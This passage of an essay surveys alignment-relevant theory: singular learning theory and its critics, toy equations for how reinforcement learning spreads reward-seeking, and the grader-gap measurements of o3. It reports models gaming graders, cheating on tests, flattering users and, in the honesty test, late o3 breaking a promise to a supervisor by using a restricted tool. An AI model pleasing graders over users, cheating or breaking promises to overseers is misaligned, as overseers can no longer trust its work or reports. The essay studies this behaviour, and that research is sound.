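Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme. One is that decades of effort would have found a theory if there were one. They reply that deep learning has only recently worked well enough to give theorists much to explain, and that the major sciences also took decades. Another objection is that theorists understand only networks far more primitive than a language model. They reply that "local" theories of single parts, such as μP, are useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. A third is that the field needs a theory of data instead, and they answer that it needs both.

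Their reply to the objection that AI will understand itself before we do is weaker. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the subject, but forecasts about AI quickly become outdated. Their stronger argument is that people who oversee AI systems will want a theory they can read.

The most relevant objection for alignment is that a theory of weights is too fine-grained to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, and they expect the field to need all three. This is reasonable but concedes a lot, since nobody can use physics to predict whether a dog will bite. *Quick Paper Review* makes the similar point that learning mechanics does not try to find the algorithm that any particular network has learned,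 let alone help anyone audit it.

### A regularity without a theory

Many worries about alignment concern reinforcement learning, where a network learns from scores. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, looked for regularities in how this stage changes the weights. The weights of a layer form a table, or matrix, and so does the change ΔW between the start and end of training. One can write any such table as a sum of simple ones, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row:

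ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The terms are ordered from largest to smallest. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, the full change contains about 16.8 million numbers, while the first term needs only about 8,200. Cai and colleagues kept only the first term, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the original model. On average, the resulting model recovered 99.17 percent of the fully trained model's performance on reasoning tests.

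That figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because the measure is a ratio of accuracies. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent. A simplified model that reaches 79.2 percent would score 99 percent on this measure but keep 96 percent of the gain. The original model, before reinforcement learning, would score 75 percent.

The first term also moves in a nearly straight line during training. Cai and colleagues forecast its later state from early checkpoints with an average error below 5 percent. By stopping early and extrapolating, they sped up training by up to 2.5 times and kept more than 96 percent of the final performance. They also report that a linear fit between the term's direction and the model's accuracy had an average R² of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is weaker evidence than the forecasts, because a direction with thousands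 of coordinates is easy to fit to a limited number of checkpoints.

Neither regularity appeared when they trained the same models to imitate worked answers or another model's outputs. That comparison makes the finding much more interesting because it ties the effect to learning from scores. The scope is less certain, because the paper lists eight models and seven training algorithms in its abstract but thirteen models and ten algorithms in its introduction. The models have 7 to 32 billion weights. The straight line also fits some parts of the network much better than others.

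Cai and colleagues are roughly where Dufay was with his first rule. They have an if-then rule and a condition under which it fails, but no derivation. They observe that reinforcement learning changes the weights far less than imitation does, but a small change need not point in a single direction. Training may also give a model habits that reasoning tests do not measure, such as flattering users. The next experiment for alignment could check whether the first term carries those habits or whether they disappear when the other terms are removed.

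### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, has attracted more interest from alignment researchers than from mainstream deep learning researchers. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents it as a way to relate training data to the structures that form inside a model. Developmental interpretability applies the theory by looking for distinct stages in training.

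The central quantity in singular learning theory is the learning coefficient, λ. The weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a region whose volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. If there are two weights, u and v, and the loss is u² + v², the region is a disc. Dividing ε by 100 divides its area by 100, so λ = 1. If the loss is (u + v)², one weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount without changing the loss, so the region is a long strip. Dividing ε by 100 makes the strip only ten times narrower, so λ = ½. In effect, each direction in which the data constrain the weights adds ½ to λ, or less if the loss rises very gently in that direction.

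Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learners, which weigh every setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. After n examples, such a learner favours the region with the lowest value of

F = nL + λ ln n

where L is the loss there. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while region B has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 50. Up to about 8,100 examples the learner prefers A, which fits worse but is less demanding. Beyond that it switches to B. The theory therefore leads one to expect sudden changes from simple solutions to more complex ones as data accumulate.

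Researchers cannot calculate λ for a real network, so they estimate it by varying the weights near their trained values and recording how much the loss rises. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) summarises the results. The estimates mark stages of learning in small transformers and distinguish attention heads (components that move information between words) whose roles researchers already knew. In 2026, other groups applied these methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' outputs.

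Small-scale tests of the theory's formulas have had mixed results. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) recovered known laws in some toy networks and found clear departures from the theory in others.

Ji and colleagues tested whether such measurements agree with an independent account of what a network is doing. They studied a language model with a billion weights that closes brackets in the right order about 60 percent of the time. They first identified a five-stage circuit for this task by switching components off and altering their outputs. They then measured how tightly the loss constrained each of 144 components at all 154 saved points in training.

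When a component's causal importance changed, the total curvature of the loss around its weights tended to change too, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, which would not help anyone find the component responsible. A measure closer to λ was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of circuit components after they had formed. Total curvature is also an older quantity that can be defined without singular learning theory. Ji and colleagues found that the standard estimation method lets each weight move by several times its own size. At that distance the model's predictions have changed, so the estimate no longer describes the trained model's immediate surroundings.

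Measuring λ also does not identify which computation has changed. At best, it helps researchers decide when to look, and they may still look for the wrong thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated sequences. The model's performance jumped only because their small contributions added up. A monitor designed to detect a sudden change in each component would have missed the whole process.

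### Skalse's criticism

The best-known dispute about singular learning theory is over whether it explains generalisation, which means doing well on examples outside the training data. A network with 500,000 weights can fit 50,000 pictures of handwritten digits in countless ways. Most of these would fail on new pictures, yet training usually produces one that works. Some enthusiasts thought the theory explained this. They reasoned that a Bayesian learner favours a low λ, that a low λ means a simple function, and that simple functions generalise.

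Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, attacked the middle step. Whether λ is low depends on how the weights produce the function, and nothing in the theory requires simple functions to have the lower value. A learner with a single weight q is enough to show this. Let its output be

f(x) = (1 − q³)x⁴

At q = 1 the output is zero everywhere, and at q = 0 it is x⁴. Near q = 0 a small error in q barely changes the output, because the error gets cubed, so λ is only 1/6 there, compared with 1/2 at q = 1. By this measure x⁴ is simpler than zero, and the learner will tend to select it when both fit the data.

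Skalse's example, a polynomial with fifteen weights, does not quite work, because ten directions stay free and λ is the same whichever polynomial the weights express. But the objection still stands, since Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, accepted in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that a learner of the kind Skalse describes must exist.

Murfet then separated two questions. He thought the theory came close to settling how a model with more weights than data *can* generalise at all, but said it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular *do* generalise on the data people give them. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also conceded that some popular accounts had misled readers, and said the theory was useful at present for understanding sudden changes during training. Skalse thought it might well help there.

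Patrick Forré, another mathematician, objected that λ already depends on how weights produce functions, and that the theory does make a quantitative claim, which is that a Bayesian learner with plenty of data has an expected error on new examples of about λ/n. This is correct, but one has to know λ first, and the theory does not explain why λ should be low for neural networks on natural data.

The exchange went better than most disputes over exploratory work because, by the end, both sides could say which claim had failed and which was still open. But the correction did not spread very far. In the 2026 comments on *Maybe I was too harsh*, a reader again assumed that the theory had explained generalisation, and one of its defenders again had to say that it had not.

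Skalse also doubted whether results about unlimited data apply to real networks, and Dmitry Vaintrob develops that worry in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The exact value of λ depends on directions being perfectly flat. Suppose the loss in the strip example gains a tiny term and becomes (u + v)² + 0.0001u². The region still looks like a strip when ε is well above 0.0001, with λ near ½, but when ε is much smaller it is an ellipse and λ is 1. Vaintrob argues that real networks have many directions that are nearly flat to varying degrees, with no clear gap between flat and steep, so the theory's exact predictions may apply only with impossibly large amounts of data.

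Vaintrob still thinks estimates of λ are valuable. He and Nina Panickssery found that the estimates tracked how complex an algorithm small networks had learned for clock arithmetic, whether the networks had memorised the answers or found the general rule. He would keep using the estimates and describe them in terms of heat and energy, without claiming that Watanabe's theorems explain them. Regnault treated his air thermometers in much the same way, and he could check them against each other without a theory of heat. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that estimates of λ have not yet passed that sort of check in large models.

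### Which of two solutions will a network learn?

A network can reach the same training loss by memorising answers or by learning a general rule. Telling these apart is close to what alignment needs, because a developer would like to know in advance which of several solutions a network will adopt when all of them fit the training data equally well.

We can use the linear network to answer a toy version of this question. Suppose two cues, shape and colour, always agree in training, and the colour signal is twice as large. The network has two weights in sequence for each cue, and the product of each pair starts at 0.001. The same equations as before show that when the colour product has grown by a factor of g², the shape product has grown by a factor of only g. Training stops when the two cues together give the right output, and by then colour supplies about 98 percent of it. In a single-layer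 network starting from zero, colour would have supplied 80 percent. If the cues later disagree, both networks will follow colour, and no one could have predicted this from their training scores.

This is a prediction about behaviour outside the training data, made before training from the strengths of the cues. The same kind of result for language models would be progress on alignment as well as on learning. But in the toy case someone specified both cues and their strengths. In a language model the competing cues might be what the user meant and what the grader rewards, and it is unclear how to measure the strength of either.

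## Is the theory of reward-seeking in reinforcement learning making progress?

When a user asks for one thing and the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's outputs) rewards another, a trained model sometimes follows the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its reinforcement learning for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data showing that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

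Reward-seeking worries alignment researchers because training cannot distinguish a reward-seeker from a model with the intended aim as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Both earn the same scores, but the difference between them matters when the grader is wrong or absent. Since 2025 a few researchers have tried to work out when training produces reward-seekers, and their work is recent enough to trace from the first intuition to the first failed replication.

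### The behavioural selection model

The theory started from an analogy with natural selection. In the behavioural selection model, published in 2025, "cognitive patterns" compete during training. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes the definition of a cognitive pattern as a "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". For example, a robot might have a pattern that grabs trash whenever trash appears in the middle of its view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens that pattern, and it comes to control more of what the robot does. How much control a pattern gains also depends on how likely the system was to have it at the start.

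In its most general form, the idea is hard to refute. It holds that training favours a pattern to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that gets it favoured, and one could say that afterwards of any pattern that spread. "Survival of the fittest" has drawn the same complaint, and biologists answer it by measuring fitness separately, for instance by checking which moths birds find harder to see before counting the survivors. Researchers could similarly measure how much reward a pattern earns, and then predict how far it will spread.

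### Four quantities

*Physics of RL* turns the intuition into equations. The essay sorts every attempt at a task into one of two classes, depending on whether the model reasons about reward and acts on that reasoning. It then tracks four things in each environment, meaning each type of training task with its own grader:

- Propensity, p, is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking.
- Skill is the average reward an attempt earns. Reward-seeking attempts have skill s, and the others have "local skill" l, so called because it consists of habits that work in one environment and may not help elsewhere.
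- Learnability is how fast each of these quantities changes with training.
- Transfer is how much a change in one environment carries over to the others.

The average reward in an environment is ps + (1 − p)l. If reward-seeking attempts earn more, there is a positive skill gap, g = s − l. The simplest case has one environment and a constant gap:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)g

Growth is slow when p is small, because there are few reward-seeking attempts to reinforce, and slow again near 1, because there is little left to replace. Under this equation, the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by g per unit of time. If p starts at 0.01, the log-odds start at −4.6 and must reach 0 for p to reach one half. With g = 0.2, that takes 4.6/0.2, or about 23 time units. If p starts ten times lower, at 0.001, it takes about 35 time units, which is only about 50% longer.

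The gap will not stay constant, however, since both skills improve with practice. At first 99 percent of the attempts use the local skill, so it gets nearly all the practice. Suppose s stays at 0.6, while l starts at 0.4 and improves at the rate

dl/dt = b(1 − p)l(1 − l)

where b is its learnability. With b = 0.01 the local skill improves too slowly. Reward-seeking reaches one half after about 28 time units and then takes over, because the local skill no longer gets enough practice to catch up. With b = 0.1 the local skill draws level after about 8 time units, when p is only a little over 2 percent. After that the other attempts earn more, and p falls back toward zero. The initial advantage was the same in both cases.

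*toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, examines a similar effect, which it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics". Geodesic focuses on the state of a model just before heavy reinforcement learning, because a pattern that is common at the start gets more practice. If that is right, developers may have more influence over the outcome before that training than during it.

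The numbers also depend on exactly how training moves p. If it follows the plain gradient of average reward with respect to the log-odds, the equation becomes

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²g

With the same starting point and the same constant gap, the pattern then takes about 541 time units to reach one half instead of 23, and a pattern ten times rarer takes more than nine times as long. Both equations are reasonable simplifications of reinforcement learning, but their predictions for rare patterns differ so much that someone would have to measure how a rare pattern grows in a real model before using either equation to judge a risk.

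### Why variety might matter

The essay's main hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the grader may help in many environments while a local habit helps in only one. Suppose a model trains on 91 environments at once, each like the case above where b = 0.1 and reward-seeking lost. Suppose also that each change in propensity carries over to every other environment at a tenth of its strength, and that local skills don't carry over. The propensity then moves 1 + 90 × 0.1 = 10 times as fast, while each local skill improves no faster than before. Under the first equation for p, reward-seeking now wins, and 48 environments would be enough.

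The essay also reports simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differ in their starting skills and in how closely they resemble one another. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant. Each tenfold drop in its starting propensity multiplies the number needed by about the same factor, which gives a nearly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In the worked example the number rises more gently, from 48 to 77 when p starts at 0.001. With the second equation it would grow roughly in proportion to 1/p, which also gives a straight line on those axes. An experimenter who plotted this relation for real models would therefore learn something about the equation for p as well as about variety.

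The result depends mostly on the assumptions that reward-seeking earns more reward on average at the start and that it transfers at least as well as its rivals. The second assumption is questionable. A reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well across environments, though it is not reward-seeking. If ordinary general skills spread faster than reasoning about graders, the same equations predict that a variety of environments will hold reward-seeking back.

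The essay has a more specific plan for testing all this than most exploratory work does. Its author thinks that analysing existing training runs would be hopeless, because nobody could isolate a single assumption in them. The plan instead uses "model organisms", language models given a known trait so that it can be studied. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about the grader helps by a measured amount, and fine-tune a model so that it starts out reasoning this way fairly often. They would then train it on each environment alone and check whether reward-seeking grows along an S-shaped curve, and faster where the skill gap is larger. Finally, they would train on several environments together, where a weaker head start should be enough if the hypothesis is right.

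### Objections to the toy model

The essay lists among its unrealistic assumptions that each attempt can be classified in one of two ways. A model might consider the grader for a sentence and then drop the thought, or act to please the grader without writing anything about it. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but their final actions favoured the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Two researchers could therefore measure different values of p on the same transcripts if one classified the reasoning and the other classified the action.

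Reward-seekers may also have several different motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, and argues that other, similar motivations are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For instance, a model might want its present habits to survive training and also aim at high scores. We can't tell from the equations which of these motivations training will produce. If two patterns earn the same reward and are equally easy to learn, the ratio between them never changes, so a model that starts with nine times as much of one as of the other also ends with nine times as much. Predicting which kind of reward-seeker will emerge therefore requires a theory of the model's starting point.

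Another reader of *Physics of RL* wanted it to account for the network capacity that skills use. A thousand separate local skills presumably take up more of a network's limited capacity than one general habit that earns the same reward, so training should settle on the general habit however rare it was at first. But if reasoning about the grader helps only a model that already has the local skill, that reasoning takes up extra capacity, and training should keep improving the local skill instead. Accounting for capacity could therefore make reward-seeking either more or less likely than the essay suggests. The essay also sets aside penalties for long reasoning, which some developers use and which would reduce the net reward from thinking about graders.

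The most serious objection is that the essay confuses whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats its grading as part of the world, when it contrasts taking actions that earn reward with thinking about the grading process. A reader imagined an AI system whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The system might seize control of its own reward signal, or it might force the user to exercise forever. Either could involve careful planning, but only in the first case does the system treat the grading process as something it can change. A system could also drift into either behaviour by trial and error, without planning.

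The essay's author replied that a reward-seeker may behave well, and that the contrast was never meant to separate good outcomes from bad ones. This clears up one misunderstanding but doesn't explain where g comes from. Attempts that mention the grader may earn more reward because the model thinks about the grader, or because it plans only in those attempts. To find out which, one could compare them with attempts in which the model plans just as carefully but has no information about how it will be graded. If these earn as much reward, the theory is about planning, and "reward-seeking" is the wrong name for it.

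### The Price equation

In November 2026 Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, described the spread of traits with an equation that George Price had published in 1970 to track inherited traits in a population. Let s now be a trait score for each output, such as 1 if the output flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be its average. Let ω be the factor by which a training step changes an output's probability. Then

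ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The first term, selection, is the covariance between the trait and the change in an output's probability. The second term, transmission, accounts for changes in the score of the same output. This term is zero for a trait that can be judged from the text alone, since a flattering reply is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user (s = 1) and half don't (s = 0), and a training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by ω = 1.2 and each other answer by ω = 0.8. The average of ωs is 0.6, the average of ω is 1 and the average of s is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. This equals the rise in flattery from 50 to 60 percent, but the match isn't a discovery, because both figures are calculated from the same new probabilities. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any training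 method, including one that rewards outputs at random.

It does help show which part of the toy model could be wrong. If the trait is reward-seeking, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the growth factors of the two kinds of attempt. The toy model's first equation has the same form, with the skill gap g in place of that difference. The factor p(1 − p) therefore comes from the algebra, and no experiment will refute it. Experiments could refute the claim that growth follows the reward advantage, and the claims about learnability and transfer.

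Soubki and colleagues use "hitchhiking" to mean changes in a trait that the reward does not target. They compare it to a Soviet experiment that bred foxes only for tameness but also produced floppy ears and spotted coats. They first tested the idea in a simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where a trait was correlated with good answers but played no part in the reward. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative.

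They then trained a small language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 training steps, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test. Hints had almost no effect on the models trained at 10 and 25 percent. The covariance estimates, summed over training, came within 0.033 of the measured change.

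Following a hint is not quite a hitchhiker like the fox's floppy ears, which did nothing to make it tame, because copying a hint that is usually right does produce correct answers. With four options, a hint that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a guess, while one that is right half the time may beat a small model's own arithmetic. If that explains the difference, one could predict before training which hints a model will learn to follow by measuring its accuracy without hints. A model that already gets 90 percent of the answers right should have little to gain from hints that are right half the time.

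A further experiment came closer to forecasting. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-weight model while it learned to solve word problems. They chose five features that were positively correlated with correct answers at the start, five that were negatively correlated and five that were roughly neutral. The covariance estimates matched the step-by-step changes with a correlation of 0.98, which again shows mainly that the sampling worked. But the positively correlated features generally rose and the negatively correlated ones generally fell, so a measurement made before training predicted the direction of change. It did not predict the size of the change or explain why most of the movement stopped after three to five steps while the model's accuracy kept improving.

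Soubki and colleagues say that the equation accounts for changes between two saved versions of a model but does not forecast the course of training. A forecast also needs a rule for how ω and its link with the trait will change from one step to the next. *Physics of RL* proposes one such rule. A natural next test would be whether that rule predicts the covariances that Soubki and colleagues have so far only been able to measure.

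### Reward-seeking in o3

In July 2026, four months before that paper, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to measure reward-seeking in large models. They defined reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Unlike the toy model's definition, this one includes a model that acts to please the grader without writing about it, and excludes a model that writes about the grader but then ignores it.

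To measure it they had to change a model's beliefs. Putting a claim about the grader in the prompt works badly, because capable models often suspect a test. They instead fine-tuned the model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks written as though the claim were true. But a change in behaviour would still be ambiguous. A model that reads that graders like for-loops, and then writes more of them, may have concluded that users like them too. So the documents also gave an opposing preference to another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, and a second copy of the model read documents with the two preferences swapped. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as a "grader gap":

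gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other authority doesn't) − (rate of f when the other authority wants f and the grader doesn't)

Here f is some feature of the output. If f appears in 70 percent of the first copy's answers and 30 percent of the second's, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the user or the leadership has a negative gap.

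They applied this to several versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests and three harmless matters of style, such as the choice of quotation marks, the gap in the grader's favour grew on average as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later versions simply absorb the documents better, but doesn't rule it out, because a model that gives two authorities equal weight will show no gap however much it has absorbed.

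A test of honesty gave the largest numbers. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turns out to be impossible without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, as a share of about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
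| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Telling the late version that graders reward finishing the task changed little, since 87 percent is close to its rate without any documents. Perhaps it already believed this. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from telling it that graders reward honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because they all dwell on honesty and promises.

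Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three copies of an open model to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each copy's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to please. Redwood Research had separately trained another copy to cheat on its tests, and its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. In a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap moved much less, which is consistent with Redwood's view that this model had taken up cheating less thoroughly. A definition based on the effect of beliefs could easily have been exact but useless, and these checks are evidence that it picks out something real.

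The gap grew during o3's training, which is informative because it could have stayed flat. Højmark and colleagues expected further training to make general strategies like following the grader more common, and their data fit that expectation. But they did not test the toy model's distinctive claim, because they studied a single run as training got longer, not as it became more varied. Almost any account in which reward shapes behaviour would predict some increase.

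*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, which may mean that the rise depends on something particular to o3's training, or that the method is hard to transfer to another model. The toy model can explain this result too easily, because its defenders could suppose that Olmo's environments were less varied, that reward-seeking started out rarer, or that the skill gap was small. Any of these may be true, but the explanation is useful only if someone measures the quantity in Olmo and finds it different. Lakatos would have called a research programme degenerating if it relied on such explanations without testing them. vigji published the code, documents and outputs, so others can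 check the result.

### Variety at fixed compute

The day before, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) had introduced a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij and six others from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want to know which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and to quantify arguments that people have mostly made in words. They report checking the framework on several models and training setups.

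A decomposition can pass such checks by adding up correctly, as the Price equation does. It is useful if it lets a developer trace a bad trait to the part of training that caused it, but evidence for a theory has to come from a prediction that could fail. The hypothesis in *Physics of RL* would yield a good prediction if total computation were held fixed. More varied training should then still make reward-seeking more common, provided that reward-seeking transfers well.

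This claim is better than the original because it holds total computation fixed. In the example with 91 environments, each environment got as much practice as the single one did before, so total training also grew 91 times, and the extra training could explain why reward-seeking became more common. Suppose instead that a developer always uses 10,000 attempts in total. Each local skill gets 1,000 attempts of practice if there are 10 environments, but only 10 if there are 1,000. A habit that helps in every environment gets practice from all 10,000 attempts in both cases. An experimenter can therefore increase only the variety of environments, and the prediction fails if reward-seeking becomes no more common.

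Developers could use the prediction to decide which training runs to watch most closely. They could not simply train on fewer kinds of task, because they also rely on variety to teach models useful general skills.

### What each step added

So far the concept has improved more than the theory. In about a year, researchers replaced a definition that depended on sorting a model's reasoning into two classes with one that an outsider can apply to a new model. That work has also produced a published failure. There have been few successful predictions, and most of them concern only the direction of a change.

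The vocabulary is also spreading. In late November 2026, Puria used the toy model's terms to ask whether a change in training alters a model's motivations or only its actions (*Puria's Shortform*, 2026). Betley argues more generally that alignment research would go better with terms that match what training does, and would judge those terms by whether they help people understand, predict and align models. By that standard, uptake is weak evidence of progress until someone uses the terms to predict a result.

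The list below gives the main steps in order, with a result that would count against each.

| Date | What it added | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The behavioural selection model: to predict whether a pattern will spread, ask what it earns and how common it was at the start. | Patterns with a measured reward advantage regularly fail to spread. |
| 2026 | *Physics of RL*: an early advantage can be lost if a rival skill improves sooner, and transfer between environments can reverse the result. | In model organisms, a larger skill gap does not speed up growth, or reward-seeking needs just as large a head start with many environments as with one. |
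| July 2026 | Højmark and colleagues: one can measure reward-seeking without relying on a model's stated reasoning, and it rose during o3's training. | The grader gap is no larger in other models trained to please the grader than in models trained to please users. For the rise, most other long training runs show none. |
| November 2026 | Soubki and colleagues: one can track untargeted traits from step to step. | A poor fit to the identity would only reveal an error in sampling or scoring. The forecast fails if a trait's initial correlation with reward does not predict the direction in which it moves. |
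| December 3, 2026 | Apollo Research: a common framework for measuring the training pressures behind a trait. | Developers remove the pressure that the framework identifies as the main cause of a trait, and the trait spreads just as fast. |
| December 4, 2026 | vigji: the rise seen in o3 did not appear in Olmo 3. | Someone repeats the test on the same versions of Olmo with better-absorbed documents and finds the rise. |

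## Can outside reviewers tell whether the work is progressing?

Funders who cannot judge exploratory theory themselves usually ask experts. In 2016, the funder Open Philanthropy did this with unusual care when it evaluated MIRI, and it published much of what it learned. MIRI wanted money for Agent Foundations, a search for a theory of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. It hoped the theory would help developers understand how advanced AI systems reason. Most of this work was deconfusion, so the reviewers had no product to test and no data to check predictions against.

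### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy wanted to learn what one more researcher would probably add, so it had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. One paper described a proof-checking program that could, within limits, reason about proofs made by programs like itself. The other four results concerned "logical uncertainty", or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to prove or disprove.

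The funder had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four papers, as did one or two outsiders from a group of seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had not written up the fifth result and wanted to keep it confidential, so it presented the result only to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda might make AI safer. At the end, the advisers and staff met for a day to compare impressions.

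Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the proof-checking paper, whose outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. They generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety, and agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning.

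One adviser described research that seemed more promising. Q-learning, a popular method by which a program learns through trial and error how much each move is worth, tends to overestimate those values. Suppose two moves are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 at random. A program that takes the higher estimate at face value will, on average, value its best move at 0.5. Double Q-learning corrects this by choosing a move with one set of estimates and valuing it with another. The researchers had found and repaired a fault in a system that people used, and MIRI's papers offered nothing of that kind.

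The comparison with a student annoyed some of MIRI's supporters. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who donated to MIRI that year, called it "bemusingly unfair". He argued that quick progress is much easier in an established field than in one where somebody still has to frame the problems, and that a good framing can make the solution look easy. Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had cared about the framing too. One outside reviewer had asked why the properties MIRI wanted its probabilities to have were the right ones.

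Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, and conceded that one could make a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It was unsure of its own assessment because few people were clearly qualified to make one. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI credit for benefits that had little to do with the papers.

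### MIRI's forecast of the reviews

Before the reviews began, the grant's lead investigator, Nick Beckstead, asked Nate Soares to predict them. He also invited Soares to propose a better test if the exercise seemed a waste of time. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) contains his forecasts and his reply to the reviewers, but no proposal for a better test. The table gives his probabilities for the outside reviews.

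| Topic of the paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logic | 20% | 60% | 20% | One outsider liked the general area but not the problem, and another was not very impressed |
| Probabilities that follow patterns | 8% | 57% | 35% | One outsider could not confirm the main proof, and another thought the paper added very little |
| Best estimates for problems too costly to solve | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
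| Proof-checking program | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |

He was about right on the first paper, too optimistic about the second and too pessimistic about the last. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. The outside reviewer who could not confirm the proof found gaps in it but suspected that the authors could fix them, and MIRI soon published clarifications.

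MIRI's more important prediction was that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why in an email before the review. He thought progress in AI safety mostly meant clearer concepts. For example, people used to joke that it might be dangerous to hold an AI system's off switch, but they now had a definite open problem of how to design a system that has no preference about whether someone presses the switch. The first proposed solution failed completely, but Yudkowsky counted it as a lot of progress because anyone who had read it would know there was a problem to solve. He expected the eventual solutions to have simple cores that a reviewer would think anyone could have found, and he said that where MIRI's mathematics looked hard, its researchers were still "flailing around".

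This may well be true, but a group that was getting nowhere could have made the same prediction. Suppose, using invented figures, that a typical reviewer is unimpressed by 80 percent of real advances of this kind and by 95 percent of failures. Someone who starts at even odds and hears one unimpressed reviewer should lower the chance of a real advance only to 46 percent. One impressed reviewer would raise it to 80 percent. On these figures a good review is much stronger evidence than a bad one, which helps explain what the funder did a year later.

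Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that neither of the two papers on probabilities was compelling by itself, and said the relationship between them was the interesting part. He also agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI. He traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs that no review of the papers could have tested. He thought it would be very hard to align systems smarter than people without a principled understanding of how those systems reason. He also thought basic research was more likely than the advisers supposed to change which kind of advanced AI people would build first.

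### What logical induction achieved

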